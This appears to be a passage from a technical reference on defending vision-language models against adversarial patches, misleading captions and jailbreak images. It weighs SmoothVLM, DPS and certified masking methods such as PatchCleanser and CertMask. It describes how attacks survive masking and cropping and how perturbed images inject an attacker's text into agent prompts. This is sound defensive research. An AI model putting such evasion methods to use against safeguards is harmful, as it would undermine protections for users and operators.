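The formula needs the value of $\alpha$ for the specific patch in the image. Sun and colleagues' measurements give only an average over the attacks they sampled, and very different populations of patches can have the same average.

Suppose that attacks survive masking in 5% of single views. If every patch survives 5% of its masks, a vote over ten views fails about three times in a million. But if 5% of the patches survive every mask and the rest survive none, the vote fails for five patches in a hundred, and no number of views changes that. Write $\alpha_P$ for the probability that masking defeats patch $P$ in one view, and $B_N(\alpha)$ for the probability that the vote succeeds. The success rate over a population of patches is

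$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[B_N(\alpha_P)\big], \quad\text{not}\quad B_N\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\alpha_P]\big)$$

An attacker who can try several patches will pick the one with the lowest $\alpha_P$, and so is not limited to the population average.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's case study has this problem. In it, an organisation wants SmoothLLM to stop at least 95% of attacks. It accepts an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, finds from the fitted curve that changing six characters is enough, and settles on ten copies of each prompt. By the formula, ten copies easily exceed the target. But if that 5% consists of particular attack strings that survive every perturbation, the defence can never stop more than 95% of attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that their assumption needs checking for each type of attack and each model. That check should include how much survival rates vary between attacks. For image patches, this means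 masking each test patch about a hundred times and recording its survival rate, since a few patches that survive nearly every mask matter more than the mean.

The estimate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a stronger text attack that searches against the complete defended system. On 50 harmful requests, models defended by SmoothLLM refused only 62% to 68% of the time, although Robey and colleagues had measured ASRs below 1%. Part of that difference may come from the judge, which again looks for refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues suspect that the true robustness is lower still, because randomness makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't remove them.

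They also computed guarantees that need no instability assumption, for harmful-request detectors that take randomly altered tokens as input. The guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o. For one built on Llama 3, it covered an average of 6.41 when the changes were confined to an added suffix. Both figures are well short of the robustness that random alteration seemed to provide in their tests, where the attack strings were 20 tokens long.

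### How classical randomised smoothing earns its guarantee

Sun and colleagues place SmoothVLM in the tradition of randomised smoothing, whose standard form comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their smoothed classifier returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ covers the image. To certify an answer, they run 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label, then 100,000 fresh copies to compute $\underline{p_A}$, a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. If $\underline{p_A}$ exceeds one half, no change to the image of Euclidean length below

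$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

can alter the smoothed label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The random sampling leads it to certify too large a radius at most 0.1% of the time.

In their proof, Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier that would give the leading label with probability $\underline{p_A}$ on noisy copies of this image, and find the one that a given change would flip most easily. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. They show that even its majority label stays the same for changes within $R$. The proof assumes nothing about how the network behaves or how the attacker searches.

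With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p_A} = 0.90$, the radius is 0.64. In the SmoothVLM example, $\alpha$ was also 0.90, but that value was an assumption about this image based on attacks on other images. Cohen and colleagues measure theirs on the image they received, and the theorem then covers every change within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Covering every permitted attack is still the standard in 2026. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to attackers who alter a picture and its text prompt together. It defines robustness by the lowest score that any permitted attack could produce, whereas SmoothVLM's formula has no minimum over attacks.

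The stronger guarantee covers much smaller changes to an image. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3, the largest in their table. Turning one pixel from black to white corresponds to a radius of 1, and by the same measure, repainting a 32 × 32 patch can take a radius of 32.

Levine and Feizi's bound for masked pixels, described in the previous section, also applies to patches. But for a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image, it can give a guarantee only if each view keeps at most 33 of the 50,176 pixels, and at 33 pixels more than 99% of the views have to agree. SmoothVLM at 15% masking keeps about 42,650 pixels. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets useful guarantees against patches by keeping one connected block or strip per view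 instead of scattered pixels. This was a step towards the deterministic certificates that covering masks provide.

Sun and colleagues' 10 to 20 runs per image serve a different purpose from Cohen and colleagues' 100,000, although Sun and colleagues compare the two and describe a 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Ten runs are enough to take a vote, but we can conclude almost nothing from them about how the vote would go on other versions of the image. If Cohen and colleagues' procedure had only ten noisy copies and all ten agreed, $\underline{p_A}$ would be 0.501 at the same level of confidence, and the certified radius would be $0.003\sigma$, which is practically zero.

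A real guarantee is possible even with free-text answers. Seferis and colleagues adapt Cohen and colleagues' method to VLMs by having a judge sort the answers into classes. They then solve the judge-error formula from the previous section for the true share of answers in the leading class. If the judge is right more than half the time, a measured lower bound on that share is also safe to use without correction when it is above one half. The resulting radius applies to small changes across the whole image, so it doesn't cover patches either, but it does hold for the image the system received.

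### Whether SmoothVLM is "certified"

Sun and colleagues offer a conditional guarantee. If masking defeats a particular patch in more than half of all possible views, their second formula correctly gives the probability that a vote of $N$ views defeats it. A defender can use this formula to choose $p$ and $N$, much as Robey and colleagues use their version, which they say holds "under the assumption" of instability.

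For patches of any realistic size, SmoothVLM has no certified guarantee in this reference's stricter sense, which requires a proof against every attack in a stated class. Its bound covers only the patches that masking usually defeats, and a defender can't check whether the patch in a given image is one of them. Sun and colleagues come close to conceding this in their limitations, where they call the work "an initial step toward establishing certified robustness in VLMs". Until there is a proof, a specification should list SmoothVLM's results under empirical robustness, along with the model, attacks and patch sizes tested.

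Even a genuine certificate is easy to misread. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it shows only that an answer is stable; the answer may still be wrong, and the image may already have been attacked. The same caution applies to SmoothVLM's votes. A patch that survives every mask produces ten matching answers, so a monitoring system should not treat a unanimous vote as a sign that the image is safe.

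## Letting answers from crops correct the answer on the full image: DPS

SmoothVLM's vote never returns to the unaltered image, which is a drawback when each view shows only part of it. A crop that leaves out a patch also leaves out part of the scene, so a vote over crops gives worse answers on ordinary images. *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, DPS, that aims to keep the protection of cropping without this loss. The VLM receives the crops' answers as hints in its prompt, then looks at the full image again and gives the final answer.

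The idea behind DPS comes from weak-to-strong learning, in which a less capable model helps train or correct a more capable one. In DPS, the VLM given a crop serves as the weak model, and the VLM given the full image serves as the strong one. DPS requires no training or access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

### From three crops to one answer

DPS has four steps.

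1. Cut three crops from the image. The centre crop is a half-size piece from the middle. The random crop is a quarter to a half of the image's size and comes from a random place. The adaptive crop is meant to isolate the main object.
2. Query the VLM on each crop, asking for an objective, detailed description and then for an answer to the user's question.
3. Shorten each response to a sentence or so.
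4. Query the VLM on the full image with the three summaries in the prompt, and ask it to re-analyse the image and answer the question.

The paper describes the adaptive crop in two ways, which matters to anyone implementing it. In the main text, a VLM picks out the main object. In the appendix, GPT-4o-mini (2024) locates the text boxes in the picture, and the crop keeps what remains. When the attack consists of printed words, as in most of the tests below, this second crop comes close to deliberately removing the attack. It doesn't help in this way against an optimised patch without letters, and it removes the evidence when the user asks about a sign or a label. GPT-4o-mini also has to examine the attacked picture to find the text boxes, so the attacker could mislead that model too.

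To defend against jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues also use the final prompt to ask the VLM to consider whether someone is leading it towards harmful topics. They also propose LLM-Secured DPS (LS-DPS), in which a text-only language model reads the question and DPS's answer, then repeats the answer if it is harmless and rewrites it if not. This checker never receives the image, so an optimised pattern cannot act on it directly. Like any harm classifier, it misses false answers that read as harmless. In a test with falsely labelled pet photographs, the ASR was 0.30 both with and without the checker.

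### Why hints might change only the attacked answers

DPS relies on the observation that a VLM is less confident in its answers when an image has been attacked. Zhou and colleagues define confidence by how little the VLM's responses vary when different prefixes precede the same question. On a clean image, the VLM kept to the correct answer when the prompt contained an irrelevant hint, and even when the question offered only two wrong options. On an image with adversarial noise that made the VLM report a horse, adding the hint "There is a bird" made it describe a bird instead.

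General warnings had no such effect. In the same examples, the VLM still reported the attacker's object when it was prompted to think step by step, warned that it might be under attack, or told not to be misled by nonexistent objects. A correct hint about the content did restore the right answer. Larger tests on three models support the finding about warnings. On misleading images, average ASRs were 0.89 to 0.96 when the models were warned of a possible attack and 0.74 to 0.86 when they were told to "think step by step".

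The evidence for the contrast in confidence is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues show it only in individual examples and report no confidence scores across a dataset. The bird example also shows that an easily changed answer moves towards whatever the hint suggests, which is a risk for DPS if the crops give the wrong hint.

An appendix offers a "theoretical justification". Let $x'$ be the attacked image, $T$ a possible answer and $T_c$ the text from the crops. A function $\phi(T, T_c)$ between 0 and 1 measures how well the two texts agree. Zhou and colleagues assume that the prompt multiplies each answer's probability by this agreement and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Dividing the result for the clean answer by the result for the attacker's target gives

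$$\frac{P_{\text{defence}}(T_{\text{clean}})}{P_{\text{defence}}(T_{\text{target}})} = \frac{P(T_{\text{clean}} \mid x')}{P(T_{\text{target}} \mid x')} \cdot \frac{\phi(T_{\text{clean}}, T_c)}{\phi(T_{\text{target}}, T_c)}$$

The appendix states that the clean answer now comes out ahead, but by its formula this happens only if the crops favour the clean answer by a larger factor than the attack favours the target answer. Suppose an attack makes the target answer three times as likely as the clean one. If the crops favour the clean answer five to one, the clean answer wins. If they favour neither, the target answer stays three to one ahead, and if they still contain the attack, the target answer's lead grows.

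The derivation assumes that the crops' text favours the clean answer. It doesn't derive the necessary factor from the size of the patch, the position of the crops or the behaviour of the model, so it proves no robustness. The multiplication is also an assumption, since nobody has shown that VLMs combine hints and images this way.

The formula illustrates the idea behind DPS. If a clean image favours the right answer by a hundred to one, a misleading crop that favours a wrong answer by five to one can't overturn it, but a crop that favours the right answer by five to one would defeat the attack in the example. DPS therefore depends on the model being much more confident in its answers on clean images than on attacked ones. It loses this advantage if an attacker keeps optimising until the target answer also leads by a hundred to one.

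### Supervision compared with voting

The main worked example is a photograph of an Abyssinian cat with a caption that calls it a Somali, a similar breed. Asked to choose between the two, the undefended VLM answers "Somali" and cites the text as its reason. The adaptive crop shows a sleek cat with a short coat, and the VLM answers that it is more likely to be an Abyssinian. It gives the same answer for the centre crop because of the short, silver-grey coat and refined features. The random crop contains only the chest and lower neck, and the VLM answers that it can't identify the breed from fur alone. When the prompt includes all three summaries, the VLM changes its answer on the full image to "Abyssinian".

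A vote would have worked here too, since two crops gave the right breed and the third gave none. The VLM's final response refers to "the cat described" and to a consensus among the observations, and it mentions no feature found by re-examining the image. In this case, DPS seems to have worked much like an informal vote, with the VLM weighting each summary.

A puzzle image with no attack shows more clearly what supervision can add. The image gives "×" a new meaning through equations such as 2 × 1 × 3 = 5, then asks for 6 × 7 × 1. Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) first treated the sign as addition and answered 14. The adaptive crop was a solid black square, the other crops cut through the equations, and all three led to wrong rules. Given these rules as hints, the VLM tested them against the full set of equations and rejected them all. It then found the correct rule, adding the first number to the product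 of the other two, and answered 13.

No vote over the answers from those crops could have returned 13. A second attempt with more reasoning might have solved the puzzle without the hints, but the hints did not prevent the right answer. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary image questions, LS-DPS scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the undefended models, while SmoothVLM scored at least 10 points below them.

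### Results on misleading images and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues tested DPS on three sets of misleading images. RTA-100 contains photographs of objects with a wrong handwritten label beside them. Self-Gen, which the cat example comes from, contains pet photographs with a sentence added at the top that names a similar but wrong breed. MultiTrust contains scenes that are visually misleading in themselves. The table gives the ASR with DPS, and its last column gives the average ASR when a single random crop replaces the three crops.

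| Model | RTA-100 | Self-Gen | MultiTrust | Average, DPS | Average, one random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.43 | not tested | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The test sets contain only images that had already fooled the undefended model. An ASR of 0.31 therefore means that 31% of previously successful attacks still succeeded against the defence, and does not measure how often attacks succeed without it. GPT-4o-mini has no MultiTrust result because too few MultiTrust images misled it.

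One random crop stops about half the attacks. Using three different crops lowers the average attack success rate (ASR) by another 12 to 21 percentage points. Against Gemini, about half of the attacks that used text still worked, a worse result than its average suggests. The paper's headline 76.3% reduction in ASR also includes jailbreaks. On misleading images alone, the three averages correspond to reductions of roughly 60% to 70%.

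It is unclear what counts as a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues define success as an answer that matches the misleading target, but the prompt they print for their judge, GPT-4o, only tells it to check whether the answer agrees with the truth. If they count every disagreement as a success, the ASR includes some answers like "I can't tell".

The choice of crop clearly affects the ASR. On Qwen-VL-Plus, the average ASR over the three sets was 0.37 with the adaptive crop alone, 0.40 with the centre crop and 0.48 with the random crop. Using three random crops instead of one lowered it only to 0.46. On Self-Gen, the centre crop (0.33) and the adaptive crop (0.31) nearly matched the full mix of three (0.30), probably because both usually leave out a sentence at the top of the picture. On RTA-100, where the label is next to the object, the mix lowered the ASR to 0.24, compared with 0.39 for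 the best single crop.

The evidence on the number of crops is less consistent. In a separate test with random crops on Self-Gen, the ASR was 0.55 with one crop, 0.30 with two, three or four, and 0.25 with five. But in the comparison of crop types, random crops on the same dataset gave an ASR of 0.44 with one crop and 0.47 with three. Zhou and colleagues don't name the model in the separate test, so a different model could explain the conflict, as could a small sample. All five ASRs in that test are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 images, in which case the improvement from four crops to five would come from a single image. These figures are therefore not a reliable basis for choosing the number of crops.

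Further tests on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) gave ASRs of 0.22 on RTA-100, 0.35 on Self-Gen and 0.16 on MultiTrust. A defence that cleans the picture with an image-generating diffusion model came fairly close to DPS, with ASRs of 0.33 against 0.25 for DPS on RTA-100 and 0.35 against 0.30 on Self-Gen.

In the jailbreak tests, much of the protection comes from parts of the system other than the crops. The table shows average ASRs over three datasets, two with harmful text added to the images and one with optimised noise.

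| Model | Safety prompt, no crops | DPS with safety prompt | Text checker, no crops | LS-DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

On GPT-4o-mini, the safety prompt without crops worked nearly as well as DPS. On Qwen-VL-Plus, a text checker alone worked better than DPS, and combining the two worked better than either. A defender concerned only with jailbreaks should therefore try the safety prompt and the checker before adding crops.

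None of the six datasets contains an optimised patch confined to one region. The results on handwritten labels and captions are useful evidence about typographic attacks, which are the harder case for SmoothVLM's random masking, but they do not give an ASR for patches like those Sun and colleagues used.

### How often a crop keeps the patch

Zhou and colleagues report that DPS fails most often because cropping does not remove the attack. How often cropping leaves a patch in the image depends on the patch's position, and the size of this effect can be calculated with simple geometry.

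Take a square image with sides of length 1 and a square crop with sides of length $c$, placed uniformly at random inside it. Along one axis, the crop starts anywhere between 0 and $1-c$. If a patch of width $w$ starts at $s$, the crop and the patch overlap along that axis with probability

$$t(s) = \frac{\min(1-c,\; s+w) - \max(0,\; s-c)}{1-c}$$

The horizontal and vertical positions are independent, so the chance that the crop touches the patch is the product of the two probabilities.

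Suppose the patch's side is one fifth of the image's, so that it covers 4% of the area, and the crop's side is half the image's. A patch in the centre has $s = 0.4$ and $t = 1$ along both axes, so every crop touches it. A patch in a corner has $t = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ along each axis, so only 16% of crops touch it.

"Half-size" could also mean half the area, with sides about 0.71 times those of the full image, so the next table covers several crop sizes. Its last column averages over patches placed uniformly at random.

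| Side of the crop | Central patch | Corner patch | Patch at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36% | 7% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 16% | 60% |
| 0.71 (half the area) | 100% | 47% | 93% |

When three crops are placed at random, each half as wide and half as tall as the image, at least two miss a corner patch 93% of the time. Crops of this size don't help against a central patch, however many are used, because each contains at least a quarter of the patch and 36% contain all of it. Crops a quarter as wide and a quarter as tall as the image miss the central patch more than half the time, but each shows only one sixteenth of the scene.

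Adding the other two crop types doesn't solve this. The centre crop always contains the whole central patch. A crop around the main object keeps any patch on that object, and Liu and colleagues' robot patches did the most damage when they lay under an object in the task. The loading-bay camera's specification allows a patch anywhere, so its defender has to plan for one in the centre.

A crop that touches a patch can still break the attack, because cutting or rescaling an optimised pattern can destroy it, much as SmoothVLM's masking does. Printed words may stay legible, however, and cropping makes them more prominent. If a crop is half as wide and half as tall as the image and contains the whole patch, a patch that covers 4% of the image covers 16% of the crop. If the system then enlarges the crop to the model's usual input size, the letters also become twice as tall.

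A crop that misses the patch doesn't always stop the attack either, because the last query of DPS includes the full attacked image. On Self-Gen, using the centre crop alone left an ASR of 0.33. That crop should usually exclude the caption, so in many of those failures the VLM probably received a crop without it and still gave the wrong breed.

Attackers can also optimise a perturbation to withstand cropping. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) tested their defence, which merges captions from several views, against a full-image perturbation optimised over crops. They scored each caption by its similarity to a correct one. Without the defence, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.722 on clean images and 0.360 under attack. When the defence used only crops as views, the score under attack was 0.359, so cropping gave no protection. With randomly masked pixels instead of crops, it was 0.687. Full-image perturbations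 are also hard for DPS. Yang and colleagues still measured ASRs of 53% and 72% with DPS on the model for which they had computed their perturbation.

### When a crop's answer carries the attack into the prompt

A crop that still contains the attack can do more harm than just wasting a query. If the VLM repeats the attacker's words in its answer, the summary puts them into the final prompt as information from an "observation agent". The final query then contains the attack twice, as pixels and as text from a source that the prompt presents as helpful.

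This happens in Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak example. The picture has the phrase "illegal traffic" at the bottom, and the user asks for steps to carry out the activity shown. The adaptive crop evidently kept the phrase, because the VLM's answer to it was about smuggling, and a summary of that answer entered the final prompt. The defence still succeeded, and the VLM's final answer described how to cross a border legally. The other two crops had led to lawful answers, and the prompt told the VLM to watch for harmful topics.

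Zhou and colleagues do not measure how often text from an attacked crop changes the final answer. The closest evidence comes from *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which tests attacks on web agents that receive a screenshot and captions of the pictures on the page. The attacker could make faint changes to one picture, which took up less than 5% of the page. When a separate open model wrote the captions and the attacker optimised the picture against that model, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text, and the GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of cases.

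The problem remained when GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and the attacker had no access to its internals. The attacker's content appeared in 38% of those captions, and the ASR was 19%, compared with 10% for the same agent without captions. Some of the difference probably comes from size, because the picture was the whole image when GPT-4o captioned it and a small part of a screenshot otherwise. A DPS crop that fails to remove a patch also makes it a larger part of the image.

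In a separate simulated test, Wu and colleagues varied the size of the attacked picture and the text around it. Raising the picture's relative size from 128/2048 to 256/512 increased the ASR from 29% to 55%. Adding text that described the original picture lowered these rates to 13% and 38%. This drop supports the principle behind DPS, since accurate text about the image weakened the attack. It also shows that DPS depends heavily on getting accurate text from the crops.

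Summarising the crops' answers is unlikely to filter out the attacker's words. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before the agent received it, the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 31% to 27.5%. Instructing the agent in its system prompt to trust the image over conflicting text, or to stop when it detected a conflict, did not help.

Kadvil and colleagues avoid one of the two routes by merging the answers without the image. A language model reads the captions from all the views and writes a new caption from the details that recur. The attacked pixels never reach this last step, but the attacker's words still can, and the language model has no image to check them against. Errors that most views share also survive. For one heavily perturbed picture of two motorcycles, most of the captions described three, and so did the merged caption.

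A defender can separately measure how often attacks on DPS succeed through the crop summaries. To do this, the defender runs the crops on attacked images, saves the summaries, and makes the final query with those summaries and the clean full image. Any attack that still succeeds must have worked through the summaries. Combining summaries from clean crops with the attacked full image instead gives the share of attacks that succeed even when every hint comes from an unattacked image.

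## Using covering masks to obtain a proof

DPS places its crops without regard to patch size, so a patch in the centre can appear in all of them. A defender can instead set a maximum patch size, design a fixed set of views for that size, and work out exactly which views a patch within the limit can affect. This makes it possible to prove that no such patch changes the answer. The proofs below are for image classifiers, whose labels a program can compare exactly.

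### Counting the views that a patch can touch

Levine and Feizi classify an image from narrow vertical strips. Each view keeps one strip and hides the rest of the image. A strip can start at any column and wraps around from the right edge to the left, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 views. They classify each view separately and give the image the most frequent label.

Suppose the strips are 19 pixels wide and the patch is 32 pixels wide. A strip touches the patch if it starts in one of the patch's 32 columns or in the 18 columns to their left. The patch can therefore influence

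$$32 + 19 - 1 = 50$$

of the 224 labels. The other 174 strips contain only clean pixels, so their labels stay the same. In the worst case, all 50 affected strips switch from the leading label to the runner-up. The leader loses 50 votes and the runner-up gains 50, which closes a gap of 100. A label that leads by more than 100 votes on the clean image therefore wins whatever the patch contains. (A lead of exactly 100 is enough only if the tie-breaking rule favours the leader.)

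Write $n_c$ for the number of votes for label $c$, $m$ for the patch width and $s$ for the strip width. The leading label $c$ is safe if, for every other label $c'$,

$$n_c - n_{c'} > 2(m + s - 1)$$

The 224 strips are a complete set, unlike Cohen and colleagues' noisy copies, so the count has no sampling error. Using all the strips also lets a defender certify more images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, Levine and Feizi certified 57.4% of validation images against a 5 × 5 patch with all the strips and 50.4% with a random sample.

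The required lead is large. If every strip votes for one of two labels, the leading label needs at least 163 of the 224 votes, although each strip shows only 8.5% of the picture. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Levine and Feizi used 25-pixel strips against a 42 × 42 patch. Their method classified 44.6% of clean images correctly and certified 13.9%.

Strips with no useful information can also produce votes for a wrong label, so Levine and Feizi let the classifier abstain when no label scores above a threshold. Many strips of a handwritten digit are blank, so abstaining raised certified accuracy on digits from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10.

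### A set of masks that leaves no gaps

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides one square in each view and shows the rest of the image, so an ordinary classifier can usually still recognise the scene. The squares form a covering mask set for patches up to the chosen size.

Let $n$ be the side of the image, $p$ the side of the largest permitted patch, and $k$ the number of mask positions along each axis. The distance $s$ between neighbouring positions and the side $m$ of each mask are

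$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions per axis, this gives $s = \lceil 193/6 \rceil = 33$ and $m = 64$. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last shifted back to end at the edge of the image.

The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and hides every 32-pixel patch that starts between 0 and 32. The second hides those that start between 33 and 65, and so on up to 192, the last place where such a patch fits. Six positions on each axis give 36 square masks, which form 630 pairs. Each mask hides 8.2% of the image.

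A patch one pixel wider might not be fully covered by any mask. For example, a 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 extends one pixel beyond the first mask and starts one pixel before the second. This matters if the system resizes the image before masking it, because resizing can blend the edge of a patch into neighbouring pixels, so the defender has to include those pixels in the patch size.

Using fewer masks makes each one larger. With two positions per axis, there are four masks, each 128 pixels wide and hiding about a third of the image. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.2% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 36 masks and 44.3% with four. For the loading-bay camera's 50-pixel patch, six positions per axis give 79-pixel masks that each hide 12.4% of the image.

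### Resolving disagreement with a second mask

At least one masked view is free of the patch, but the defender doesn't know which. A majority vote doesn't help, because usually only one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch, and the attacker may control the labels for the other 35. PatchCleanser therefore tests the minority answers with a second mask.

1. Query the model on the 36 views with one mask each.
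2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, find the most frequent label. Take each view with a different label, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and query the model on the resulting two-mask views.
4. If all the two-mask views built from one of these minority views agree, return their label.
5. If no minority view passes this test, return the most frequent label from the first round.

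Suppose the model answers "clear" for 35 masked views of the loading-bay camera's image and "not clear" for one. The bay may be blocked, with a patch that makes the model answer "clear" in every view except the one where the patch is masked. Or the bay may be clear, with a patch that makes the model answer "not clear" in a single view. The first-round answers are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those answers can be right in both.

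The second mask separates the two cases. If the bay is blocked, the "not clear" view contains no part of the patch, and adding another mask doesn't change the answer as long as the obstruction stays visible, so PatchCleanser returns "not clear". If the bay is clear, the "not clear" view still contains the patch. One of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer back to "clear", so the minority view fails the test and PatchCleanser returns "clear".

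### The proof

The proof requires the model to give the correct label on the clean image under every pair of masks, and also under every single mask. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness. With $F$ for the model, $\mathbf{x}$ for the clean image, $y$ for the correct label and $\mathcal{M}$ for the mask set, the condition is

$$F(\mathbf{x} \odot \mathbf{m}_0 \odot \mathbf{m}_1) = y \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{m}_0, \mathbf{m}_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

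Here a mask is 0 inside the hidden square and 1 elsewhere. Choosing the same mask twice gives the 36 single-mask views, and choosing two different masks gives another 630 views, so checking the condition takes 666 queries per image.

Now let $\mathbf{x}'$ be the same image with a patch of any content, and let $\mathbf{m}^*$ be a mask that hides the patch. The two images differ only under that mask, so

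$$\mathbf{x}' \odot \mathbf{m}^* = \mathbf{x} \odot \mathbf{m}^*$$

Every view that includes $\mathbf{m}^*$ is therefore identical to a view of the clean image, and the model labels it $y$. PatchCleanser can return a label at three points, and the label is correct at each.

- If all the first-round labels agree, the label under $\mathbf{m}^*$ is among them, so they agree on $y$.
- If a minority view passes the second-round test, one of its second masks was $\mathbf{m}^*$. That two-mask view gives $y$, so the label on which they all agree must be $y$.
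- If the most frequent first-round label is wrong, the view under $\mathbf{m}^*$ is in the minority. It still gives $y$ under every second mask, so it passes the test, and PatchCleanser returns $y$ before it can fall back on the wrong label.

The algorithm always returns a label, so it always returns $y$. The proof holds however the attacker chose the pixels, even if the attacker knows the model, the masks and the algorithm. It requires that identical views give identical labels. A VLM that samples its words at random meets this condition only if the defender makes its output deterministic.

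### PatchCleanser's accuracy

Xiang and colleagues report clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that meet the two-mask condition. Their best classifier was a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into tiles, as many VLM encoders do. It classified 84.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly without a defence. The table gives its results with 36 masks and one square patch anywhere in the image.

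| Largest patch, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

For a patch covering 2% of the image, the best earlier method in PatchCleanser's comparison had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%. PatchCleanser's own certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

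These results come from a classifier that Xiang and colleagues trained on pictures with two large squares blanked out. Without that training, certified accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 59.4% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, but from 71.7% to 18.4% on photographs of house numbers with a 2.4% patch. A defence that leaves a VLM unchanged relies on the model's existing tolerance of masks, so the defender needs to measure that tolerance on the intended task.

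A separate test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs shows why certified accuracy is useful alongside measured results. PatchCleanser's accuracy was 77.2% under an attack with 100 optimisation steps and one random patch position, and fell to 69.9% with 200 steps and ten positions. Its certified accuracy was 63.6%, which means no attack within the stated class could reduce accuracy below that figure.

An operator can't tell from certified accuracy whether a particular camera image is safe, because the check needs the clean image and its correct label. The operator has only the received image, which may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not guarantee correctness for individual images in use. A certified accuracy of 62.1% is an estimate of how many similar images would pass the check, and the rest may or may not be vulnerable. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that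 may already contain a patch. Its proof compares labels under as many as four masks at once, so the masks may hide more of the image than PatchCleanser's pairs do.

### Detecting an attack without recovering the answer

Minority Reports, a method from 2020, detects attacks with a single round of covering masks. If all the masked views agree on a label, it returns that label; otherwise, it raises an alert. If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every mask, no permitted patch can make the system return a wrong label. At least one mask hides the patch, so that view still gives the correct label, and any view that gives a different label triggers the alert.

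This guarantee is easier to obtain because it never requires the model to be right under two masks. With the same masks and a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3% of ImageNet photographs for detection, compared with about 62% for recovery. But the strict rule also raises an alert for any disagreement on a clean image, so clean accuracy was also only 74.3%. When they relaxed the rule to raise clean accuracy to around 84%, certified detection fell to about 60%, close to PatchCleanser's recovery result.

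An attacker can also trigger alerts on purpose. That may be acceptable for the loading-bay camera if someone can go and look, but it is less so for a driverless vehicle, which still needs an answer.

When all the masked views give the same answer, at least one of them contains no part of a permitted patch, which a unanimous SmoothVLM vote does not guarantee. The answer may still be wrong, but the patch alone did not produce it.

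### CertMask's single-round rule

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims to recover the correct label with only one round of masks. It arranges the masks so that each possible patch lies completely under at least $k$ of them, with $k = 6$ in the main tests. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most frequent one.

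On ImageNet with a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5%, the latter 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's. However, their theorems prove only that the masks cover each patch often enough, not that the voting rule returns the correct label, and there is a simple counterexample to the second claim.

By CertMask's formula, the 2% setting needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the correct label, and the attack also fails in a seventh view. The correct label has seven votes and the attacker's label has 1,169. No label appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the attacker's label. A seventh correct vote is quite plausible because neighbouring masks hide nearly all of the patch.

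The loading-bay example shows that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem, because a blocked bay and a clear one can produce the same single-mask answers. Single-mask correctness can guarantee detection, but guaranteeing recovery requires more information.

The reported figures suggest that Lyu and colleagues counted images on which every single-mask label is correct. For a 3% patch, they report 78.6% with one grid of masks and the same figure when that grid is repeated six times. Shifting the grids to create new views lowers the figure to 74.0%, as expected if each new view adds another chance for an error. The 75.5% for a 2% patch is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues certified for detection. Until someone proves that the voting rule works, defenders shouldn't treat CertMask's figures as certified recovery.

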